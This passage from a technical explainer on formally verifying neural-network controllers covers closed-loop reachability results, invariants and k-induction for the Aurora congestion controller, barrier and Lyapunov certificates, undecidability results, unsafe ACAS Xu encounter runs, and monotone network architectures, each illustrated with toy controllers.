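| Spacecraft docking | 40 s, 40 steps | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance | No tool settled it |
| Pole on a cart | 10 s, 500 steps | Balance almost perfectly from 8 s onwards | CORA proved it for a smaller set of starts |

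The two answers for the single pendulum concern the same network. immrax assumes that the controller updates continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and under that assumption it found a run in which the pendulum reaches the permitted range too late. A verdict on a closed loop thus depends on how often the network reads its inputs. (For another benchmark, on attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues' table lists a refutation by immrax, while their text describes a proof.)

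For the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. How a controller is trained can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. In a navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal 30 steps later. CORA took 412 seconds to prove this for a conventionally trained controller, but 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states.

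Spacecraft docking remained unsolved even though simulated runs looked fine. CORA's bounds grew until they were useless, and JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of initial speeds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of the spacecraft's position and the only such requirement in the benchmark set. In the cart benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps. CORA's proof covers starting ranges 40% as wide as the original ones, which is only 2.6% of the original volume because there are four state variables.

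Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, tests whether a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, which the ACAS Xu properties don't cover. Networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and for ten seconds the aircraft must not come within 100 feet of each other vertically. The pilot can choose among several accelerations when following an advisory, so many runs are possible. To simplify this, the tools modeled a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration or one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer.

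For three of the four initial climb rates, at least one of these assumptions leads to a violation. This refutes the full requirement, because the pilot could act this way. The fourth passes under both assumptions, but this doesn't prove the full requirement. A pilot who varied the acceleration could receive different advisories and follow a path that neither check covers.

### Splitting in the middle of a run

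In September 2026, *Closing the Loop* introduced CLIPPER, which applies branch and bound to the whole chain. It divides time into steps with forward Euler and builds a graph with one copy of the controller and the physical equations for each step. It encloses the nonlinear equations between linear functions, so bounds can pass through the physics as they do through the network.

CLIPPER first computes a box of possible states for each step from the previous step's box alone. This is quick but discards all dependence between steps. If the boxes are too loose to prove the specification, CLIPPER carries linear formulas in the starting state through the chain. It still uses the boxes at this stage because the lines that enclose a curve depend on the range they have to cover.

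When the formulas are also too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem. It can divide the starting set or a unit's range, as ordinary verifiers do, or the states at an intermediate step. For h, this last option could mean treating runs whose second rate is below 0.55 separately from the others. CLIPPER chooses the split that it estimates would improve the bounds most. In a test on two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, allowing intermediate splits reduced the volume of the final sets by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 compared with splitting only the starting set, and took 25% and 15% longer.

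To verify that a system reaches a goal, CLIPPER looks for a single step at which all possible states are inside the goal. This is stricter than requiring every run to reach the goal at some step, since different runs may get there at different times. Splitting the starting set solves this problem, because CLIPPER can then use a different step for each piece.

*Closing the Loop* tested CLIPPER on 12 specifications from last year's closed-loop competition, whose benchmarks were the same as this year's. Eight of them hold in the discrete-time version, and CLIPPER proved six:

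| System | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart on a spring, staying within limits | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Simple car model | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Navigation, conventional training | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, training on sets | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |

Both tools failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. CORA was faster on the car and both navigation tasks, probably because the set of possible states rotates as the vehicle turns, and CORA's shapes can rotate with it. CLIPPER outputs each set as an upright box, and a square turned by 45 degrees needs a box √2 times as wide. This compounds, so after eight turns the box is 16 times as wide as at the start, even though the square is back in its original position.

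CROWN-Reach produced results for only four of the 12 specifications here, compared with verdicts on ten of the 12 benchmarks in this year's competition. The CLIPPER team had adapted it to discrete time, so the weaker result may be due more to that adaptation than to the original tool.

Discrete time also changed some results. Three specifications that tools proved in this year's competition, one for the single pendulum and two for the cart on a spring, fail in CLIPPER's versions. The two failing cart specifications require the cart to reach a target region within five seconds. The controller influences the cart's motion only weakly. A frictionless spring swings with constant amplitude, but forward Euler with half-second steps multiplies the squared amplitude by 1.25 at each step. After ten steps the simulated cart swings about three times as widely as the real one, so it misses a target that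 the real one reaches.

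## How can a guarantee last beyond a fixed number of steps?

A chain of k copies covers only k decisions. Suppose a sender starts at half the link's capacity and raises its rate by 1% of capacity at every step. It stays within capacity for 50 steps and exceeds it at step 51. A 50-step check would pass both this sender and one that stops raising its rate at full capacity.

A finite check can refute an "always" claim by finding one bad state, and it can prove an "eventually" claim if every run reaches the goal before the horizon. But checking a finite number of steps cannot by itself prove "always", and a finite run cannot refute "eventually" unless the requirement sets a deadline or the run returns to an earlier state and can repeat forever.

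Proofs that cover an unlimited number of steps rely on mathematical induction. The verifier checks that no single step leads from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one, instead of following runs from the start.

### Invariants

An *invariant* is a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave once it is inside. It proves an "always" claim if three conditions hold:

1. Every permitted starting state is in the set.
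2. From every state in the set, every possible next state is also in the set.
3. Every state in the set meets the requirement.

Only the second condition involves the network, and it covers a single step. It is a reachability specification on the function that computes the next state, with the invariant as both X and Y.

The toy controller h from the temporal section changes the rate r by h(r) = 1 − 1.5r, so the next rate is 1 − 0.5r. The permitted starting rates, [0.8, 1], all lie in the set [0.5, 1]. A rate of 1 leads to 0.5, a rate of 0.5 leads to 0.75, and the rates in between lead to values in between, so every rate in the set leads to another rate in the set. The rate therefore never falls below 0.5, however long the connection lasts.

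Loose bounds can make even this one-step check fail. If a verifier bounds the rate and the change separately, it adds [0.5, 1] to [−0.5, 0.25] and gets [0, 1.25]. Splitting doesn't help, because a rate of 1 leads to exactly 0.5 and leaves no margin. The wider set [0.4, 1] leaves a margin because it leads to [0.5, 0.8], and splitting it into six pieces of width 0.1 is enough to prove it invariant. This shows only that the rate never falls below 0.4. A verifier that carries formulas in r through the step can prove the original claim without splitting.

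A requirement can be true at every step and still not be an invariant. The set of rates of at least 0.5, with no upper limit, contains 1.2, which leads to 0.4, outside the set. No permitted run reaches 1.2, but the second condition does not depend on where runs start. Somebody has to notice that the rate also never exceeds 1 and add that limit to the set. Finding such extra facts is usually the hard part, and Amir and colleagues note that no algorithm can do it in every case.

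### k-induction

*k-induction* can sometimes replace the missing fact. It assumes that the requirement held for the last k states, not just the last one, and has two parts:

- **Base case:** the requirement holds for the first k states of every run from a permitted start.
- **Step case:** no sequence of k acceptable states, starting anywhere, leads to an unacceptable one.

For h and the requirement r ≥ 0.5, the step case fails with k = 1 because of rates such as 1.2. With k = 2 it succeeds, without anyone having to supply an upper limit on r. If two successive rates are both at least 0.5, the first cannot exceed 1, because otherwise the second would be below 0.5. The second rate then lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and the third between 0.625 and 0.75. The base case also holds, because the first two rates lie in [0.8, 1] and [0.5, 0.6].

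When the step case fails, the counterexample may start in a state that no real run reaches, so the result is inconclusive. The usual response is to increase k, but sometimes no k is large enough. For example, a loop might start with x between 0 and 1, double x at every step, and be required to keep x at or above −1. The property holds, but the step case fails for every k. The sequence −0.25, −0.5, −1 consists of three acceptable states and leads to −2, and starting from a negative number closer to 0 gives an arbitrarily long sequence of this kind. The invariant x ≥ 0 proves the property by one-step induction because it holds at the start, doubling preserves it, and it implies x ≥ −1.

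Amir and colleagues built k-induction into whiRL 2.0. For each k, the tool runs a bounded search from the permitted starting states, which may refute the requirement, and an induction query, which may prove it. It increases k until one of them succeeds or time runs out. Both queries use k copies of the network, so they get harder to solve as k grows, as with any other chain of copies.

For a liveness requirement, the induction query is a search for k successive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good. If no such sequence exists, every k successive states include a good one, so good states keep occurring forever. This proves more than "eventually", because it sets a deadline of k steps. The method therefore can't prove an "eventually" claim that holds without a deadline common to all starting states. For example, a sender that doubles its rate at every step will reach half of capacity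 from any positive starting rate, but lower starting rates take longer, so no single k covers them all.

### What k-induction proved about Aurora

Amir and colleagues proved two liveness requirements for their version of Aurora. For persistently excellent conditions, they used k = 2 to prove within a few seconds that the sender raises its rate at least once in every two decisions. This proof conflicts with the original whiRL's two-step cycle. For persistently poor conditions, proving that the sender eventually slows down required k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

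In the proof for poor conditions, dropping a requirement from the search strengthens the conclusion. The original whiRL looked only for runs that return to an earlier state, so even its eight-step check did not rule out longer cycles or runs that never repeat. The induction query does not require a repeated state and covers every sequence of five states. Each of these sequences contains a decrease, so every infinite run must contain one too.

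Safety claims about Aurora's individual decisions don't need induction. Every history is a permitted start, so any bad state that exists is reachable. Therefore, if one copy of the network stays within a limit for every history in a region, the limit holds whenever a run enters that region.

Amir and colleagues searched for such limits by bisection. They call the results invariants, although these are limits on single decisions and not sets that the loop can't leave. They knew that Aurora sometimes cuts its rate in excellent conditions, so they looked for the largest possible cut. The tool keeps the input ranges fixed, uses the verifier to check whether the output can fall below a trial value, and halves the range of possible limits after each check. Ten checks narrow that range about a thousandfold, and the whole search took seconds.

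In a second search, the tool looked for the sending ratio above which Aurora always slows down on links with small buffers. The researchers then trained several copies of Aurora to similar average rewards. Some copies failed to slow down only if the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. For others, slowing down depended on the ratios' absolute values instead. The copies had learned different rules for heavy packet loss, and this difference could not be seen from their average rewards.

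### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

An interval is a sufficient invariant for h. But a physical system with several state variables often needs a curved region that no short list of limits can describe. Engineers then describe the region with a function called a *certificate*, which assigns a number to each state.

A *barrier function* B is a certificate for safety. In one common form, a verifier has to establish that:

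- B(s) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state s;
- B(s) > 0 for every state s that violates the requirement;
- if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state s′.

The states with B ≤ 0 then form an invariant that contains no bad states. For h, the function B(r) = |r − 0.75| − 0.25 is at most 0 exactly on the interval [0.5, 1].

A *Lyapunov function* V is a certificate for convergence and works rather like a measure of energy. It is 0 at a chosen target state and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at every step until the state reaches the target. For h, V(r) = |r − 2/3| works, because

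|(1 − 0.5r) − 2/3| = 0.5 × |r − 2/3|

so each step halves V. This proves that every run converges to 2/3, although no designer would want it to. The certificate confirms that the loop approaches the target, but the designer has to choose a sensible one.

Because V never rises, the states with V below some value c also form an invariant, provided the conditions hold throughout that set. Near the target, the decrease shrinks towards 0, which leaves the verifier no margin. A designer can exclude a small region around the target from the check, but the proof then shows only that runs reach this region.

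*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) places both kinds in a wider family. *Ranking functions*, which computer scientists use to prove that programs finish, play the same role for "eventually" claims. A ranking function is never negative and falls at every step until the run reaches the goal. If it takes real values, it must fall by at least some fixed amount each step, because otherwise it could keep falling towards a positive limit without the run ever reaching the goal. For the sender that doubles its rate, the number of doublings still needed is a ranking function, which proves that every run reaches the goal even though no single number of steps is enough for all of them.

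Engineers traditionally built Lyapunov functions by hand from the physics of a system. In a newer approach that Abate describes, a neural network learns the certificate from samples of the system's behaviour, and a solver then checks the conditions on all states. The two steps alternate until the check succeeds. Nobody has to trust the training, because a sound checker rejects an invalid certificate. However, failure to find a certificate proves nothing about the system. For systems with random disturbances, similar conditions apply to the expected next value of the function, and the conclusion may hold only with a certain probability.

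### Certificates in the 2026 competition

Two benchmarks in this year's neural network verification competition consist of such checks. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| | cersyve | LSNC-ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Type of certificate | Safety | Convergence |
| Problems | 12 | 80 |
| Conditions hold | 6 | 68 |
| Conditions fail | 6 | 12 |
| Tools that settled every problem | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck |

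The cersyve benchmark is based on nine common control tasks with two to six state variables. It merges the controller, the system's equations and the certificate into one network, so verification becomes an ordinary reachability problem with two inequalities as the output condition. One requires that the certified set contain no state that breaks the constraints, and the other that the controlled system cannot leave the set. The input region is the entire bounded state space, whereas most other benchmarks use small boxes around examples.

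Each certificate has two versions, one from initial training and one after fine-tuning. Half pass and half fail, which suggests that the fine-tuned versions pass and the others fail, but the totals do not report the two groups separately. Three other tools found all six counterexamples but proved none of the certificates. The two inequalities also do not constrain the size of the safe set, which matters in practice, so a certificate that marks no state as safe would satisfy both.

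LSNC-ReLU concerns a controller for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Each problem is to decide whether the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout a ring-shaped region, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. A proof for one ring no longer applies once a run has moved further in, so a full guarantee needs proofs for rings that together cover everything down to the neighbourhood of the target. Only the two tools in the table proved any of the 68 true cases. NNV found nine of the 12 counterexamples and PyRAT found eight.

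The quadrotor benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation. A failed check in either benchmark refutes the certificate but not necessarily the controller, since a different certificate function might work for the same system.

### Controllers with memory

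Aurora's only memory is the ten-interval history in its input. A *recurrent* network has its own memory, a list of numbers that it updates at each step and uses at the next. The state of the closed loop then includes these numbers, so a run repeats only if both the memory and the surroundings repeat, and an invariant has to restrict both.

Hosseini and colleagues verify temporal formulas for such networks, including systems with several networks at once. They combine three methods, each of which can deliver only some verdicts:

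| Method | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded check | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search for a repeating run | No | No | No | Yes |
| Invariant | Yes | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the method works in some but not all cases. An invariant that contains no goal state can refute an "eventually" claim, because no run ever reaches the goal.

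A repeating run is called a *lasso* because an initial stretch leads into a loop. The search keeps only the states that runs can reach without meeting the goal, and checks whether a run returns to an earlier state. It needs exact constraint solving, because loose bounds would include states that no run visits and could produce a false repeat.

However, the printed algorithm can wrongly report a lasso. It does so whenever the set of states at one step overlaps the set at an earlier step, but the shared state may belong to two different runs. Suppose a sender starts anywhere between 10% and 30% of capacity, adds 10% at every step, and must eventually reach 90%. After one step its rate is between 20% and 40%, which overlaps the starting range, so the algorithm would report a violation even though every run reaches 90% within eight steps. The paper's definition of a lasso requires a single run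 to return to a state it has already visited, and the implementation may follow that definition.

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two directions. The inner search starts with the permitted starting states and repeatedly adds the states that the loop can reach next. If a step adds nothing new, the collected states form the smallest possible invariant. The outer search starts with the whole state space and applies the loop repeatedly. If every state that remains after some number of steps meets the requirement, the requirement holds from then on for any starting state, and the tool checks the earlier steps directly.

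The toy controller h shows why both searches are useful. From [0.8, 1], the inner search adds [0.5, 0.6], then [0.7, 0.75], then [0.625, 0.65], and so on. Each interval is closer to 2/3 than the last and none lies inside the earlier ones, so the search never finishes. The outer search starts from all rates between 0 and 1. One step leads to [0.5, 1], which proves the rate never falls below 0.5.

### Balancing a pole forever

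One experiment tested the "always" methods on a cart that balances a pole. The cart had to stay within one unit of the centre and the pole within a fixed angle of the vertical, at every future step. Hosseini and colleagues trained three recurrent networks and tried four angle limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees:

- A network with one layer of 16 units failed every limit, and each refutation took less than three seconds.
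- A network with two layers of 16 units passed every limit, in 5 to 12 seconds each.
- A network with one layer of 32 units passed the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds. Two of the wider limits ran out of time, and the search for the third took over two hours without finding an invariant.

A pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within any wider limit, so the 41-second proof proves all four cases for the third network, although the tool handled each one separately.

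Three of the proofs for the second network came from the outer search at its first step. But the stated range of angles extends to 24 degrees, and a single step can't bring every pole in that range within 9 degrees of the vertical, let alone 4.5. The ranges or the algorithm used in the experiment must have differed from the printed ones, so the scope of the guarantees is uncertain. These guarantees also apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's motion.

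A second experiment checked whether a pendulum eventually swings up to a near-vertical position, using four tolerances and a search depth of 20 steps. Checking the smallest network, which had ten units, took between 32 and 183 seconds per case. A network with 20 units took between 36 minutes and almost two hours. For a network with two layers of ten units, three of the four cases reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds. The pendulum starts from a range of positions, so the validity of any refutation here depends on whether the program looked for true lassos or only for overlapping sets.

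### What no verifier can settle

For systems made of linear pieces, an algorithm can always decide whether a property holds over a fixed number of steps, given enough time. Hosseini and colleagues prove that without a limit on the number of steps, the general problem is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can give the right verdict in every case. Their proof uses the fact that a recurrent network can simulate any computer program. Asking whether the network's output eventually exceeds a threshold can then amount to asking whether a program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

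Reachability is undecidable even when the network has no memory. Hosseini and colleagues point out an error in an earlier proof of this, which Lomuscio had published with other co-authors. The proof relied on building a discontinuous function out of ReLUs, which is impossible because combining continuous functions in this way always produces a continuous function. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) does prove the result for feedforward ReLU networks, even with a trivial environment, integer weights and a single starting state. Three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers are enough, as is a single hidden layer if the numbers of inputs and outputs are not fixed. The closed loop provides the memory because each output becomes the next input.

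A search with an ever longer horizon will eventually find a run to a bad state if the loop can reach one, but it may continue forever if the loop can't. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* identifies a broad class of environments for which such a one-sided procedure exists, by representing the network and its environment as automata that read infinite sequences of symbols. No procedure can find a proof whenever a loop is safe, because running it alongside the search would settle every case, and the problem is undecidable.

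These results concern exact real numbers, which can store unlimited information in their digits. A controller on a real computer has finitely many states, so a program could in principle check them all. For Aurora's 30 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, that means up to 2^960 states, a number with 289 digits.

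## Does meeting one type of specification imply meeting another?

In general, no. Three toy controllers are enough to show that meeting any two of the types does not guarantee the third. Their inputs are the condition score c and the current rate r, as a fraction of the link's capacity, and a positive output raises the rate. The requirements are:

- Reachability: whenever c and r both lie in [0.8, 1], the output is at least 0, so the rate does not fall.
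- Monotonicity: for any fixed r, the output never falls as c rises from 0 to 1.
- Temporal: if r starts in [0.8, 1] and c stays in [0.8, 1], the rate rises at step 1 or step 2.

| Controller | Output | Reachability | Monotonicity | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| g | ReLU(c − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(c − 0.9) | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| h | 1 − 1.5r | Fails | Meets | Meets |

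The zero controller never changes the rate. In good conditions, g outputs between 0.3 and 0.4, so the rate rises at once. However, its output is lower at c = 1 than at c = 0.9. The controller h ignores c, so it is monotone in c. It lowers the rate at step 1 and raises it at step 2.

Failing one requirement doesn't imply failing another either. The controller ReLU(c − 0.5) meets all three requirements, and −0.1c fails all three. ReLU(0.8 − c) meets only the reachability requirement, 0.1c − 0.2 only the monotonicity requirement, and h(r) − 0.01c only the temporal one. All eight combinations are therefore possible, so knowing whether a controller meets two of the requirements never determines whether it meets the third.

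This applies to the types in general. Particular specifications can still imply one another if their regions and limits fit together.

### Verdicts on Aurora

Results on trained networks point the same way. For each specification template, NN4SysBench generates ten random cases. Lin and colleagues number Aurora's reachability templates 101, 102 and 2, its monotonicity template 3 and its temporal template 4. The NN4SysBench website lists these verdicts:

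| Template | Type | Mid-size network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Reachability, good conditions | 10 hold | 10 fail |
| 102 | Reachability, bad conditions | 10 fail | 6 hold, 4 fail |
| 2 | Reachability | 10 fail | 10 fail |
| 3 | Monotonicity | 10 fail | 10 fail |
| 4 | Temporal | 10 hold | 10 fail |

(The website's own descriptions are out by one, and present template 2 as monotonicity and template 3 as temporal. The paper's numbering fits the results better. Template 4 is the only one without a verdict from Marabou, which could not process Aurora's chain-models. On the other four, Marabou and α,β-CROWN agree on every count.)

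The mid-size network has the same dimensions as the original Aurora. Like g, it meets a reachability specification and a temporal one but is not monotone. It also fails two other reachability templates, so a network can meet one specification and fail another of the same type.

A simple bias could explain much of this pattern. A network that raises its rate almost everywhere would never slow down in good conditions and would speed up after conditions improve, but it would also speed up in bad conditions. The mid-size network's verdicts fit this bias, and the large network's mostly fit the opposite one. The counts aren't enough to confirm either explanation, because a case fails if even one input violates the specification. But if the mid-size network does have this bias, its passing the temporal specification is not evidence that it responds to improving conditions.

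Ten cases from one template are also more like one test than ten independent ones. In nine of the table's ten cells, all the cases got the same verdict.

A network can meet two requirements that are independent of each other. The benchmark's versions of Pensieve, a video controller, come in three sizes and passed all 60 of their reachability cases and all 30 of their monotonicity cases. α,β-CROWN could not process their chain-models, so there are no temporal results for them.

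### ACAS Xu in the closed loop

The ten standard properties of ACAS Xu concern single advisories, but the system's purpose is to prevent collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked directly whether it does. They assumed conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. The two aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. A run is unsafe if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

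The method has three steps:

1. Round the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. A finite number of network runs then covers every case.
2. Divide the unsafe states into 1,267,200 groups and work backwards from each group, one second at a time, to see whether any permitted start leads there.
3. Replay any unsafe run on the original networks, without rounding.

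Within a minute, the search found unsafe runs that remained unsafe in the replay. In one, the system orders a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but the slow aircraft it is steering can't get out of the way. A check of single advisories could easily pass this behaviour, since turning away from an approaching intruder looks correct. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. In another run, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back.

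Of the competition's 186 single-step checks on these networks, 47 fail, so the networks are not an example of a system that met every single-step specification and still caused collisions. However, all 45 networks meet property 1, and proving this did not rule out these runs.

Random simulation would have been a slow way to find the problem. About one simulated encounter in 88,000 was unsafe when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and about one in 21 million when their vertical separation was changing.

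Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a narrower set of conditions, with the aircraft flying at speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. That proof covers the version with rounded inputs, not the original networks. They found an unsafe run of the original networks at 964 feet per second.

### When single-step checks settle a temporal claim

If a reachability specification guarantees an output strictly above 0 throughout a region R, the rate rises whenever a run is in R. Every run that enters R by step k therefore includes a rise by step k. If runs never leave R, the rate rises at every step. This is why g meets the temporal requirement, which assumes that c stays in [0.8, 1].

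The inequality must be strict, because the zero controller satisfies "at least 0" everywhere. Runs also have to reach R in time. If every interval in Aurora's starting history is bad, the last history in a five-step chain still contains six bad intervals, even when all the new ones are good, so a specification for entirely good histories covers none of the five decisions.

Staying in a region can also conflict with always speeding up. Suppose R is the set of rates from 0.5 to 1 and the output is at least 0.1 throughout R. If the output is added to the rate, as with h, every run leaves R within six steps. More generally, the output of a continuous network that is positive on a closed, bounded region has a positive minimum there, and repeated increases of at least that size eventually exceed any limit on the rate.

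The loop can stay in R forever in two ways. First, R may place no limit on the rate, for example if it only requires good conditions. On a real link, though, a rate that keeps rising will eventually make conditions bad. Second, the output may shrink towards 0 at the edge of R. For example, the controller 0.5(1 − r) raises every rate r with 0.5 ≤ r < 1, but the rate never reaches 1.

If a single-step specification fixes every decision, it also determines the answer to every temporal question. ACAS Xu's networks are compressed versions of a large lookup table, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design that restores the table's decisions. A *safety net* stores part of the table in boxes. If the current input falls in a stored box, the system uses the table's entry; otherwise it uses the network. The combined system agrees with the table across the whole operating domain,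 so it also behaves identically in the closed loop. Any proof about the table therefore also holds for the combined system, but the combined system would also cause any collision that the table would cause.

### From monotonicity to output ranges

If a network is monotone in all its inputs over a box, its lowest output occurs where every input is lowest and its highest output where every input is highest. Running the network on those two inputs gives its exact output range, without bound propagation or splitting. Aurora's box has 30 inputs and 2^30 corners, about 1.07 billion, but a monotone version would need checking only at the best and worst corners. If that version did not lower the rate in the worst conditions that count as good, it would not lower it in any better conditions.

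This shortcut depends on a proof of monotonicity. For g on [0.8, 1], two runs would miss every output above 0.3.

Monotonicity can also extend a guarantee from isolated points to the gaps between them. The specification for the learned database index needs a separate entry for the gap between each pair of neighbouring keys. Suppose neighbouring keys u and v are at positions p and p + 1, and the prediction f is within ε of the true position at both. If f is monotone, any key x between them satisfies

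p − ε ≤ f(u) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(v) ≤ p + 1 + ε

These are the same limits as in the original entry for that gap. So monotonicity and the error limit at the stored keys together imply all 149,999 entries of the 150,000-key index. Checking a stored key takes one run of the network, so the verifier only has to prove that a function of one input is monotonic. Lin and colleagues plan to add compound specifications of this kind to their benchmark.

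Monotonicity also makes it unnecessary to check every stored key. If the error is at most 900 at every 100th key and at the last one, it is at most 1,000 at all the stored keys between them. The prediction for a key at position q, between checked keys at p and p + 100, lies between the predictions for those two keys. It is therefore at least p − 900, which is no less than q − 1,000, and at most p + 1,000, which is no more than q + 1,000. About 1,500 runs would be enough, instead of 150,000.

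The compound specification is stricter than the original. Suppose an index predicts position 40,300 for the 40,000th key and 39,900 for the next. Both predictions are accurate enough for a database that tolerates errors of 1,000 positions, but the index is not monotone, so it fails the compound specification. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to train a monotone index that is accurate enough.

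### Networks that are monotone by construction

A designer can avoid the monotonicity proof by building a network that cannot violate the specification. The simplest way is to use only non-negative weights and nonlinear functions that never decrease, such as ReLU or tanh. Raising an input then can't lower any value in later layers, including the output. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces this design to work by Archer and Wang in 1993.

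With ReLUs, however, this rule is too restrictive. Sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, and applying a ReLU keeps them convex, so the network's output cannot rise quickly and then level off. A congestion controller might reasonably need such an output, for example min(2c, 1), which levels off at c = 0.5. A convex function's value at 0.5 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 1. If the network's output is within e of the target at 0 and 1, it is at most 0.5 + e at c = 0.5, where the target is 1, so the error there is at least 0.5 − e. The error must therefore be at least 0.25 somewhere, however large the network is.

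One remedy, from 1997, is the *min-max network*. It computes groups of linear functions with non-negative weights, takes the minimum within each group, and then takes the maximum of those minimums. These networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a newer remedy by Runje and Shankaranarayana. The designer assigns each input +1, −1 or 0. For +1, the first layer uses the absolute values of that input's weights, so the output can't fall as the input rises. For −1, which all 30 of Aurora's inputs would need, it uses the negatives of those absolute values. For 0, it leaves the weights unrestricted. The network also combines nonlinear functions of different shapes, so its outputs needn't be convex. For example, the mirror image of ReLU, m(x) = −ReLU(−x), rises up to 0 and then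 stays flat, and 1 + m(2c − 1) is exactly min(2c, 1).

A monotone network can't represent a non-monotone function, even if its architecture can represent every monotone one. A fully monotone Aurora could therefore never speed up more when congestion is clearing than when the link has been clear all along.

### Differences of monotone networks

Most networks should not be monotone, but a difference of two monotone networks still has bounds that are easy to compute. Suppose f = P − N, where P and N never decrease. Over a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b,

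P(a) − N(b) ≤ f(x) ≤ P(b) − N(a)

A function with bounds of this kind is called *mixed-monotone*. The toy controller g has the right form, with P = ReLU(c − 0.5) and N = 2·ReLU(c − 0.9). On [0.8, 1] the formula gives [0.1, 0.5], the same as interval bounds. This range is too loose to prove that the output is at least 0.2.

Writing the same function another way avoids the need for splitting. Let P = min(ReLU(c − 0.5), 0.4), which levels off at 0.4, and let N = ReLU(c − 0.9). The difference P − N is still g, but the bounds are now [0.2, 0.4], which prove the requirement.

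Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) proved in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* that such bounds can't be narrower than the function's *total variation*, the sum of all its rises and falls along a path on which no input decreases. On [0.8, 1], g rises by 0.1 and then falls by 0.1, so no choice of P and N can give bounds narrower than 0.2. The exact range, [0.3, 0.4], is half as wide.

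Fingerhut and colleagues train P and N together and add a penalty for wide bounds to the training objective. They compared methods on networks of this kind that had learned a function with one input. With eight layers, the results were:

| Method | Width of bounds, relative to sampled range | Time, relative to the difference method |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of monotone networks | 1.05 | 1 |
| Zonotopes | 1.44 | 32 |
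| CROWN (linear bounds) | 1.26 | 256 |
| α-CROWN (optimised linear bounds) | 1.00 | 20,600 |

Fingerhut and colleagues found that the new design lost little accuracy. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was at most 0.011 below that of an unconstrained network. The size of the penalty matters more. Without a penalty, the bounds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as wide as the sampled range. A small penalty reduced this ratio to 1.02 or less with almost no change in accuracy, but one 100 times larger lowered R² on a model of a tank system from almost 1 to 0.86.

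Plain interval propagation gives exactly the same bounds on these networks but takes about 11 times as long. The tightness therefore comes from the architecture and training, and the extra speed comes from evaluating only two corners. Depth also matters. In another test, the bounds for two-layer networks were almost six times as wide as the sampled range, whereas zonotope bounds for ordinary networks were only 8% wider than the sampled range. All these tests involve small prediction tasks, so they don't show how the design would perform as a controller or an image classifier.

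An existing network can benefit from the idea without retraining. The method in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) first bounds the slope of the output with respect to each input. If a slope never changes sign, one end of that input's range gives the lowest output and the other the highest. If it might change sign, the method adds an error term proportional to the width of the range. On [0.8, 1], g equals 0.3 at both ends and its slope may be anywhere from −1 to 1. The method therefore widens 0.3 by 0.2 in each direction, which again gives [0.1, 0.5]. It helps most on regions where the network is monotone in most of its inputs.

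### Monotone loops

If the whole closed loop is monotone, single-step checks can be enough to give a guarantee for all time. A loop is monotone if a higher state always leads to a next state that is at least as high. Some standard models of road traffic are monotone, because in them having more cars now never leads to fewer cars a moment later.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, used monotonicity to find barrier functions. Their method requires that any state above an unsafe state also be unsafe. Traffic jams are an example, since a jammed road stays jammed when more cars are added. They proved that, under this condition, a monotone loop is safe if and only if a *monotone* barrier function exists.

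The proof that B works then needs only a finite number of checks. Divide the states into boxes, and let F be the function that computes the next state. For a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, and a threshold δ, the check in its simplest form is:

if B(a) ≤ δ, then B(F(b)) ≤ δ

If a state x in the box has B(x) ≤ δ, then B(a) ≤ δ too, because a is no higher than x. The check therefore applies and gives B(F(b)) ≤ δ. Since b is no lower than x, B(F(x)) ≤ B(F(b)), so the next state also stays below the threshold. Two more sets of corner checks confirm that the starting states are below the threshold and the unsafe states are above it.

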